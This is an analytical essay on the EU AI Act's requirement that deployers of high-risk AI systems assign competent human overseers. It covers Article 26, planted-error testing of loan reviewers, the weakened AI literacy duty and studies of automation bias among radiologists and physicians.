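The objection is weakest when a checker fails without anyone noticing, because nobody postpones a decision or calls a consultant over a problem they don't know about. Regularly testing the checker with planted errors could reveal such a failure. These tests require a few people who know which errors to plant and can tell whether the rest of the file is sound, but not a whole department of practised reviewers.

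## The competence that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires

If a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require its reviewers to have the "necessary competence", so the bank will not be free to decide on cost alone how much skill they keep. The Act sets no minimum, such as catching half of all errors, and it leaves open whether reviewers need the competence only when they start the job or for as long as they do it.

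### One sentence with four requirements

Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

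Natural persons are human beings, so a bank can't satisfy the rule by having a second AI system check the first. The Act doesn't define competence, but it lists training separately, which suggests that a course certificate alone doesn't prove competence. Authority means that the overseer may act on her judgement, so a loan officer who needs her manager's consent every time she departs from the score has little authority.

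Support plausibly includes time, information and tools. A loan officer who reviews 20 applications in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, but at 60 a day she has only 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists staff, money, information and computing power among the resources for people who manage risk. The code is for developers of general-purpose AI models and doesn't bind a bank that only uses AI, but the list is a reasonable guide to what support could mean.

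Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own resources and activities to carry out the oversight measures that the provider, usually the system's developer, indicates. A bank can therefore use full-time reviewers or have loan officers take turns. It has less freedom if the provider's instructions call for reviewers with lending experience, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions.

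### What the system must let an overseer do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The article, reprinted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a loan officer.

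| What Article 14(4) lists | What it could mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | She knows that it often misjudges self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she tends to agree with the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what chance of default a given score stands for |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She sees that the system has got an applicant's income wrong and rejects its score |
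| Intervene in the system or stop it | She knows how to halt the scoring |

AI literacy covers most of this, but overriding a score also takes domain expertise, because the loan officer has to recognise that the particular score is wrong. "Necessary competence" in Article 26(2) most naturally means whatever competence an overseer needs to use these five options. Otherwise a bank could comply by assigning oversight to someone who is able to override a score but can't tell when to do it.

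Article 14(5) of the Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule requires more overseers but doesn't specify how skilled they must be, and two people who have both lost the ability to compare faces may well make the same mistake.

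A second overseer can also weaken the first one's sense of responsibility. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they worked through an example of AI in hiring with two designated overseers. They recommended defining each person's role more clearly.

### Who has to comply, and when

The duties apply only to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists credit scoring among them, along with uses in employment, education and law enforcement. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring must still comply if a loan officer makes the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that there is no exemption for systems with a human in the loop. The law firm Arthur Cox reports the same position from the European Commission's draft guidelines, which treat human oversight as a condition of compliance.

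Article 26 does not cover most of the workplaces discussed so far. Drafting supply contracts, calculating depreciation and writing ordinary business software are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Aircraft come under separate aviation law. Polyp-detection software is probably covered, because the Act classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk. In the other cases, any duty to keep reviewers skilled has to come from other laws, professional rules or contracts with clients.

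The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It did not change Article 14 or Article 26.

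Another rule could delay the duties much longer. If the first copy of a system came into use or onto the EU market before the relevant date, the Act applies to that type of system only once its design changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in 2026 and never changes it could therefore still be exempt in 2031. Frequent updates may end the exemption sooner, depending on which count as significant design changes. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

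A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the same limits for breaches of the Act's transparency rules. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Under the 2026 amendment, the lower figure is the limit for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. For such a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €3 million instead of €15 million. Authorities can also issue warnings and take other measures.

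National authorities handle most enforcement against deployers, and for banks the authority is usually the financial supervisor. In its summary of the amendment, Data Protection Report noted that most member states were not on track to set up their authorities by the August 2026 deadline.

### Recital 91 and the missing definition

The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, come closest to describing competence. Recital 91 calls for overseers with "the necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority" to do their tasks properly. AI literacy alone may not be enough, because "in particular" introduces examples and the competence needed to do a task properly depends on the task.

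*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding by themselves, although authorities and courts read the articles in their light. Recital 91 can therefore support the view that AI literacy is part of competence, but it can't remove domain expertise from what Article 26 requires. The recital also doesn't specify how long competence must last.

The European Commission's guidance doesn't yet fill the gap. Its May 2026 draft guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, according to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an announcement by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The Commission's plans for 2026 include separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The amended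 Act lists Article 26 as one of the subjects of those guidelines.

Technical standards may help less. Langer and colleagues mention two being prepared in 2025, a European framework on trustworthy AI and an international standard on human oversight. But the main purpose of the European standards is to show providers how to comply. A standard could specify what a scoring system must display to a loan officer without addressing whether she can still judge an application.

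### Competence at the start or throughout

Article 26(2) can be read narrowly, to require that an overseer be competent when the deployer assigns her to the job, or broadly, to require that she stay competent for as long as she does it. No court has ruled on this, since the duty doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's report on the code of practice, lawyers usually approach such questions by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding rules and the purpose. They also consider proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

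The narrow reading relies on the verb "assign", which describes an act at a particular moment, and on the requirement that the persons assigned "have" the competence. Elsewhere the Act is explicit about continuing duties. Deployers must monitor how the system operates, keep its logs for at least six months and, if they have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, update the assessment when it is out of date. Article 26(2) contains no such instruction, and no requirement of recent practice like the one aviation rules impose on pilots. Proportionality also favours the narrow reading, because a bank facing a fine in the millions should be able to tell what it has to do. It can check a person's experience when it appoints her, but the text doesn't specify how often to check again.

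But the same verb also governs authority and support. If the bank took away a reviewer's right to override scores a week after appointing her, it could hardly claim that it complied because she had that right on her first day. If authority and support have to last, competence presumably does too.

Article 14 also supports the broad reading. It requires systems that people can oversee effectively throughout "the period in which they are in use", and it calls for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Its purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and someone who applies for a loan in the system's fifth year needs that protection as much as someone who applied in the first. On the narrow reading, a bank could continue to comply while its reviewers' skill declined and the protection weakened. The 2026 amendment is a further hint that the broad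 reading is right, because it softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy and added that deployers need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy, but added no such sentence to Article 26.

The broad reading is more convincing, mainly because Article 26 also requires overseers to have authority and support. The narrow reading's point about proportionality still helps decide how much testing a regulator can demand. A small lender with two reviewers shouldn't need the same testing programme as a large bank.

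The choice between the two readings matters for deskilling but hardly for never-skilling. Whenever a bank appoints a new reviewer, it assigns oversight again, so she must be competent at that point under either reading. Only the broad reading also covers a veteran who was competent when she started but has since lost the skill.

### The test in data protection law

European law already has a similar test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a loan can be such a decision. A company can't avoid the restriction by having an employee approve the decisions without reviewing them. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explained that human involvement must be meaningful. The person must have the "authority and competence"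 to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The GDPR test is clearer about timing because it applies to each decision. A loan officer who can't judge an application in year five doesn't meet it, even if she could have judged the same application in year one. The test is also clearer about what the competence is for. Someone who can change a loan decision for good reasons has to know about lending as well as AI.

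The two laws use competence differently, though. In the GDPR guidelines, it helps determine whether a decision counts as fully automated, which the law allows only under certain conditions. Article 26 requires competent overseers for every high-risk system, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could interpret the word differently in the AI Act. Still, Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR's demand for meaningful involvement.

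A bank has to satisfy both laws, because Article 26(3) leaves a deployer's other legal duties in place. Even if a court adopted the narrow reading of the AI Act, a bank whose reviewers could no longer judge applications might break the GDPR by treating its decisions as human ones.

### A bank's reviewers in year one

Suppose a bank introduces an AI system in January 2028 to score personal loan applicants. No copy of the system was in use before December 2027, so Article 26 applies. Ten loan officers who used to decide applications themselves now review the scores.

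One application shows what they need to know. The bank lends only if an applicant's monthly repayments, including those for the new loan, are at most 35 percent of their income. The system counts the €3,600 a month coming into this applicant's account as income, calculates that her repayments of €1,100 take 31 percent of it, and recommends approval. But €1,000 of the €3,600 is her employer reimbursing her travel costs, so her income is €2,600 and the repayments take 42 percent of it.

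If an AI system counts a loan applicant's reimbursed expenses as income, the reviewer can catch the mistake only by opening the bank statements, noticing that some of the money arrives in uneven amounts, and knowing that reimbursements are not income. Knowing that AI systems make mistakes is not enough. A loan officer who has read thousands of statements will probably look for such payments without thinking about it.

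In year one, most of the ten officers should qualify. They have the domain expertise, and the bank can add a course on the system, the right to override it and enough time. Three other employees would be more doubtful choices:

- A loan officer with the same experience who may not override a score without her manager's consent lacks authority.
- A data analyst who understands the system but has never assessed a loan probably lacks the competence to review individual applications.
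- An experienced loan officer who has had no introduction to the system lacks training and may misread the scores.

For this first group, work records, a description of their powers and a test after the course would be reasonable evidence. But experience doesn't guarantee that someone handles AI advice well. Johannes Walter of the German research institute ZEW told Andrews that judges have a lot of legal training, but there is little research on how to help them assess such advice better.

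### The same bank in year five

By 2032, the original work records are four years old. The bank might point to its override rate instead. Suppose reviewers overrode 8 percent of scores in year one and now override 2 percent. The bank can't tell from the rate alone whether the system has improved, the reviewers are deferring to it, or they no longer see the errors.

Loan losses are not much better evidence. Defaults can take years to appear, and they reveal only mistakes in approved loans. If the system wrongly rejects an applicant and the reviewer agrees, the bank never finds out that she would have repaid. Yet wrongful rejections are among the harms the Act is meant to prevent.

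A test with planted errors would be more informative, provided the bank ran one before introducing the system and kept the results. The system's logs can't replace this baseline, because they record what the system did and the bank may delete many of them after six months. In the invented results below, each reviewer gets the full files for six faulty applications mixed with sound ones, but no scores. By year five, five of the ten original officers have left, and the bank has replaced them with people who have only reviewed scored applications.

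| Reviewers | Faulty applications | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten loan officers, before the system | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| All ten reviewers, year five | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Five original officers, year five | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Five newer reviewers, year five | 30 | 12 | 40% |

Most of the overall fall of 20 percentage points comes from the newer reviewers, who found 40 percent of the errors. The original officers have barely changed, so deskilling explains little of the fall. Under either reading of Article 26, the bank would have to show that a 40 percent detection rate was enough when it appointed the newer reviewers. If the original officers had instead fallen to 40 percent, the bank might comply with Article 26 on the narrow reading and breach it on the broad one.

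A small lender would struggle to get such clear results, because with 20 faulty applications per round instead of 60, a fall from 75 to 55 percent could easily be due to chance. The bank also has to count false alarms and repeat the test with the scores visible, as in Gan and Gan's tests. Even then, it would have to justify its own target, because the Act doesn't specify whether 55 percent is acceptable.

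Two other rules affect what the bank must document. Under Article 26(5), a financial institution fulfils its duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules of financial services law. This covers only monitoring, so it doesn't prove that the reviewers are competent. Banks that use AI to check creditworthiness must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, as the German technology association VDE notes. That assessment must describe the human oversight, so the bank can use it to record who its reviewers are and how it knows they can do the job. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for these assessments.

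### Different competence for different roles

The data analyst who doesn't qualify to review applications may be the best person for another kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Real-time oversight covers individual outputs, such as one applicant's score. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns over time and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight involves enforcing legal and contractual duties. At the bank, these roles could go to loan officers, data analysts and compliance officers, respectively, and one person could hold more than one.

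This division makes "necessary competence" easier to apply, because the bank can ask what each role requires instead of looking for people with every skill. It also shows that the loan officer's skill is most at risk, because it came from work that the system has taken over, while the analyst still practises hers by monitoring the system.

The roles can't fully replace one another. If the system miscounts repaid expenses in one application out of 200, an analyst looking at overall approval rates will probably see nothing unusual, so someone must still be able to recognise the error in an individual file. A loan officer who finds it should report it to the analyst, who can check whether other applicants are affected.

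The competence required also depends on the aim of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching better results together than either the person or the system could alone. If the bank can postpone loan decisions during an outage, its reviewers may not need to be fast enough to handle the normal load by hand, but they still need enough skill to detect errors.

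The paper offers a template for recording the abilities, authority and responsibilities of an organisation's overseers in each role. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it revealed unclear responsibilities. They didn't test whether organisations that use it catch more errors. A bank that filled it in would have a clear account of the competence it expects of its reviewers, but would still need evidence that they have it.

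### Whether competent people can oversee AI at all

Article 26 assumes that suitable people can oversee AI. Ben Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a review of 41 policies. He argues that, on the available evidence, people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He adds that the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting the agencies and vendors behind them avoid responsibility. He proposes that agencies first be required to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process.

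If Green is right, keeping loan officers skilled could be counterproductive, because a bank could point to its expert reviewers to defend a scoring system it should never have bought. His review concerns governments, and a private bank doesn't need democratic approval for its software, but the evidence about how people respond to algorithms is relevant to both. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

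The Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. Article 14 treats it as a safeguard against risks that may persist after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and risk management. This answers the charge that oversight excuses bad systems, but only if authorities enforce those requirements.

Other researchers accept much of Green's criticism but want to improve oversight rather than give up on it. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues for institutions designed on the assumption that overseers are fallible. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's warning about an illusion of control and propose clearer roles, better information and long-term investment in skill. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That is close to Green's demand for evidence,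 so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do until the evidence exists. Green would hold back the algorithm until then, whereas the Act lets deployers use a compliant system without first proving that their own overseers catch errors.

### Checklists and practical tests

To enforce Article 26(2), an authority would have to decide what counts as proof. Langer and colleagues compare two approaches. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training and been told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This check is easy to carry out, but the bank in the example could tick every box in year five while its newer reviewers missed 60 percent of the errors.

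The alternative is to watch overseers work for a set time and record whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override the system correctly. This measures what the Act is meant to achieve, but it takes money and people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running practical tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. Their paper is a position paper, so they did not try either approach in a real organisation.

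They also point out that some of what overseers must protect has no agreed measure. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that can't all be met at once, so the bank would have to choose one before it could grade reviewers on spotting unfair scores. Miscounted income is easier to test because the right answer is known. But a test built only from such errors could measure the reviewers' arithmetic and lending knowledge well while leaving out discrimination, which is one of the main reasons for regulating credit scoring.

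Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. A bank could make its case more credible by writing down its target and test method before it sees the results.

How often to repeat the tests is also unsettled. Langer and colleagues mention updates to the AI system and changes of staff as possible times to retest. Tests at those times would catch a new kind of error or an unprepared recruit, but a veteran's skill can fade while the system and the team stay the same. To detect that, the bank would also have to test at fixed intervals, which it could set by how much its reviewers' results had changed between earlier rounds.

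## AI literacy training compared with experience of the task

A bank that finds practical tests too expensive could send its reviewers on a course about AI instead. The EU AI Act encourages such courses through a separate duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 and covers far more organisations than Article 26 will. Whether a course can make up for a lack of experience in lending, or in any other task, depends on which errors the reviewers have to catch.

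### The literacy duty and how it changed

Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that providers, deployers and affected people need to "make an informed deployment of AI systems". The definition also includes awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. It doesn't mention knowledge of the task, though informed use of a credit-scoring system arguably requires knowing about lending. The training that regulators suggest is mostly about AI. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, proposes starting with the basics of data and AI, moving on to the organisation's own systems, and ending with technical, legal or ethical training for particular roles, all of which a loan officer could probably complete without looking at a loan application.

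Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping this duty. Under the proposal, the Commission and the member states would only have had to encourage literacy, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Parliament wanted to keep a duty on employers but weaken it to a duty of "support". It adopted this negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final wording follows that position closely.

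Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers of AI systems have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* explain that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

Suppose a firm's reviewers attend a two-hour course and most of them fail the quiz. The firm would have struggled to claim that their literacy was sufficient under the old wording, but under the new wording it can cite the course. The Bundesnetzagentur warns, however, that a lack of AI literacy can still count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet the stricter requirements of Article 26(2).

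Article 4 mentions experience only as something employers must consider when they choose their measures. An experienced lawyer and a trainee may need different courses, but Article 4 doesn't require the employer to keep the lawyer in practice. The literacy duty applies in every sector and to organisations of every size. A law firm that uses an AI system to draft supply contracts must therefore support its reviewers' knowledge of AI, but Article 26, which would require the reviewers to be competent, doesn't cover that use.

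### Whether a checker has to be an expert

Checking often takes less skill than doing. Someone who can't solve an equation can still check a solution by substituting it, and comparing a quotation with its source is easier than writing the essay that quotes it. Checking AI may also take a different skill, because AI makes some errors that human experts rarely make. A senior lawyer has probably never had a colleague invent a court case, so her experience gives her little reason to look up every case in a draft. Someone who has learned that language models invent sources will look them up. If most AI errors are of this kind, overseers can learn what they need from AI literacy training.

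Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, a paper mainly about protecting oversight from attackers, that an organisation may train people who are not experts in the task to detect AI failures. In their medical example, one such person monitors how the system functions overall, while medical professionals judge the individual outputs that require their knowledge. The bank divides work between its data analyst and its loan officers in a similar way, but the medical example doesn't show that the analyst could do the loan officers' part.

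The argument for task experience is that plausible errors look like correct work, so a reviewer can notice one only if she knows the task well enough to have her own idea of what the correct work would be. If she knows only that AI systems make such errors, she has a reason to look harder but doesn't know where to look.

### A citation, a dose and a clause

The Commission's guidance, as Data Protection Report (2025) summarises it, lists hallucination as a subject for training staff who use generative AI. Suppose an AI system drafts a legal brief that cites a judgment no court ever gave. A reviewer with this training searches a database of judgments and finds nothing. This check takes almost no legal skill, and a program could do it. But if the judgment exists and the system has misinterpreted it, she needs legal training to recognise that the court decided a different question, though AI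 literacy may prompt her to read the judgment in the first place.

Drug doses are harder to check. Doctors often treat rheumatoid arthritis with a low weekly dose of methotrexate, and patients who take that dose every day by mistake can die. If an AI system writes "15 mg daily" instead of "15 mg weekly", a pharmacist will probably see the error at once, and a careful reviewer without medical training can find it by comparing each dose with a reference book. But if the system correctly writes "weekly" and the patient's kidneys are failing, the usual dose may be dangerous because the kidneys clear methotrexate from the body. The reference book contains a warning about this, but the reviewer has to realise that it applies and find the kidney results in the patient's file. Hospital software could also raise an alert if it has those results.

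If a supply contract has no cap on price increases, the reviewer has nothing to look up, because the error is an omission. A course on AI may lead her to reread the contract, but it won't help her see what is missing. A checklist of standard terms would, but someone with domain expertise would have to write it.

AI literacy is therefore most useful when a reviewer can compare the output with a reliable record and tell which entry applies. Such checks are also the easiest to automate. If firms automate them first, human reviewers will increasingly be left with errors that take domain expertise to catch. The examples show what a reviewer would have to know, but people who know enough may still accept the AI system's output.

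### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists' experience affects their reliance on AI suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

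The 11 least experienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The table gives the share of mammograms each group rated correctly, as reported by Sánchez.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
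| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The very experienced radiologists did only 2.6 percentage points better than the inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was correct, but 25.7 points better when it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would conclude that five months of experience was nearly as good as 15 years. AccComp's managers were in a similar position, since the reports looked the same whether or not the accountants understood them.

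Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The wrong suggestions may have done less harm than the differences imply, because the scores in the first column include the help of a correct suggestion, and the radiologists might have scored lower without any suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong for 30 percent of the last 40 mammograms, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that failed so often. The study cannot separate the effect of experience from selection, since people who read mammograms for 15 years may have been unusually good at it from the start.

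Experience seemed to protect people more completely in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the software marked something that was not an aneurysm. The inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced readers.

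One of the false alarms marked an infundibulum, a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off, which can resemble an aneurysm. A reader who knows the anatomy can look at the marked spot and dismiss the alarm, but knowing only that such software raises false alarms isn't enough to identify which ones are false. This may be why experience helped more here than with mammograms, where the suggestion was an overall category with no particular spot to examine. But the study had only nine readers across three levels of experience, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the software's suggestions could have affected the result considerably.

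Neither study included AI literacy training, so they show how much experience helps when AI is wrong, but not whether a course could replace it. According to the radiology society RSNA, Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons, showing them the probability of each output, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

### Physicians who had taken a course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 registered physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

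Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then graded the diagnostic reasoning.

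The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the average gap understates the gap in those cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

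The trial shows that physicians can follow bad advice even after a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done much worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial, examined how access to a language model affected 60 physicians. All of them had received AI training, so the trial can measure what the model adds for trained physicians but, again, not what the training adds. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on a series of such studies, reports significant gains in diagnostic accuracy but also continued automation bias when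 the model is wrong. Trained physicians may therefore diagnose more accurately with AI overall and still be poor at catching its errors.

People may also misjudge how well their training has worked. In the pilot exercise reported in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish when it had helped them from when it had misled them. These students had little medical experience, so the result may not apply to doctors. But experienced people can misjudge themselves too, as Gillen's airline pilots did, so an employer learns little by asking reviewers whether they feel ready to oversee an AI system.

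### Experts who follow a wrong answer

People sometimes follow an AI system even when they recognise what it has missed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested residents, doctors still training as specialists, on breast images accompanied by risk estimates from a language model. When the estimate was wrong but the residents had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the estimate 19.4 percent of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3 percent of evaluations.

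These residents could read the image, so more practice at reading images would probably not have helped. They may have deferred on the plan because it affects a patient, while the category is only a label. Or they may have lacked domain expertise in planning treatment because they had practiced it less.

Expertise in a field also doesn't make someone good at noticing AI errors in general. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a fictitious treatment and an AI system that wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked moderately well for both kinds of patient in one experiment and didn't work at all in another. The physicians could have discovered the classification error from the results, but they kept trusting the AI, and in the second experiment they also failed to notice that the treatment didn't work.

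Because the treatment was made up, the physicians had no experience of how it should work. They were in much the same position as laypeople, and they did not catch the error. This fits the view that domain expertise helps reviewers because they know what to expect in a given case. It also suggests that an experienced loan officer may be no better than anyone else at overseeing a system for a kind of loan she has never handled.

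According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians tended to use a language model's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement deferred to it more. This supports having reviewers write down their own answer first. A short course can teach that habit, but it helps only if reviewers can produce an answer worth comparing with the AI's, and a newcomer who has never drafted a supply contract may have nothing to write down.

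### An experiment that would compare the two

None of these experiments compared people with and without AI training at different levels of experience. A large law firm could make this comparison by recruiting experienced drafters and newcomers, then giving a random half of each group a 20-hour AI literacy course. Everyone would then review the same drafts, some sound, some with invented citations and some with missing clauses.

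If training can replace experience, newcomers who took the course should find about as many missing clauses as experienced lawyers who didn't take it. If it can't, the course should help both groups check the citations but hardly help the newcomers find missing clauses. The firm would have to compare d′, which measures how well people distinguish errors from correct work, rather than the share of errors found, which could rise merely because the course makes people more suspicious.

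The firm can't assign ten years of experience at random, but it could assign a third group of newcomers to spend the same 20 hours drafting contracts without AI and getting feedback from a senior lawyer. Comparing the groups would show which use of the 20 hours teaches newcomers to find more errors. Twenty hours of drafting is a small part of an apprenticeship, so a poor result for this group would not prove that experience is worthless.

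### Why employers may prefer courses

An employer needs records to show it has complied with Article 4. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording each measure's type, content, duration and participants. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the Commission's guidance, internal records are enough and organisations don't need to issue certificates. Lewis Silkin interprets the new wording to mean that employers should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify each person's competence. If ten reviewers take a 20-hour course, the employer can record 200 hours of training and file the attendance list the same day.

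Experience is harder to document than training. A lawyer's CV lists her years in the job but doesn't show whether she spent them writing contracts or reviewing AI drafts. If she wrote contracts for ten years and then reviewed AI drafts for two, her CV shows twelve years of experience, although her drafting skill may have been fading for the last two. To document her practice properly, the firm would have to record what she did without AI and have someone judge how well she did it.

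Practice also costs more. If the firm adopted the reactor operators' minimum of 56 hours a quarter, each reviewer would spend 224 hours a year drafting unaided, more than eleven times the length of the course. For ten reviewers, the firm would have to pay for 2,240 hours every year. It would get some usable contracts in return, but no proof that it complies with Article 4.

A firm with a limited training budget therefore has a reason to choose the course even if it suspects that practice would catch more errors. This is a prediction from the incentives, and none of the studies measured how employers divide their budgets. Courses are easy to find, and some providers advertise them as a way to comply. For example, AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) presents the German learning platform's free courses as support for meeting Article 4. A course is a sensible choice if invented citations are the main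 risk, but the employer may then mistake attendance for evidence that its reviewers can find a missing clause.

Testing AI literacy would be better than counting hours, but good tests for workplaces are scarce. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) cites a 2024 review in which Lintner found that the validated tests were designed for students and the general population. Interface advises against introducing a certificate before better tests exist, because it could become a box-ticking exercise.

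The brief proposes three levels of AI literacy, each with different evidence. For general staff, a record of awareness training is enough. For people who use AI in their jobs, the employer also explains in writing how the training fits their roles and the risks. For those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, the employer documents an assessment of their competence and reviews it at least once a year or when the system changes.

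The competence Interface describes for overseers is specific to the AI system. It includes recognising malfunctions, detecting bias and knowing when and how to override an output. A bank could test all of this with questions about its scoring system and still not know whether a loan officer would notice that an applicant's income includes reimbursed travel costs.

The bank could close this gap by adding loan files with planted errors to the same assessment. A record that a reviewer found nine of twelve errors and raised two false alarms takes more work to produce than an attendance list, but it is as easy to file and is much better evidence that she can do the job.
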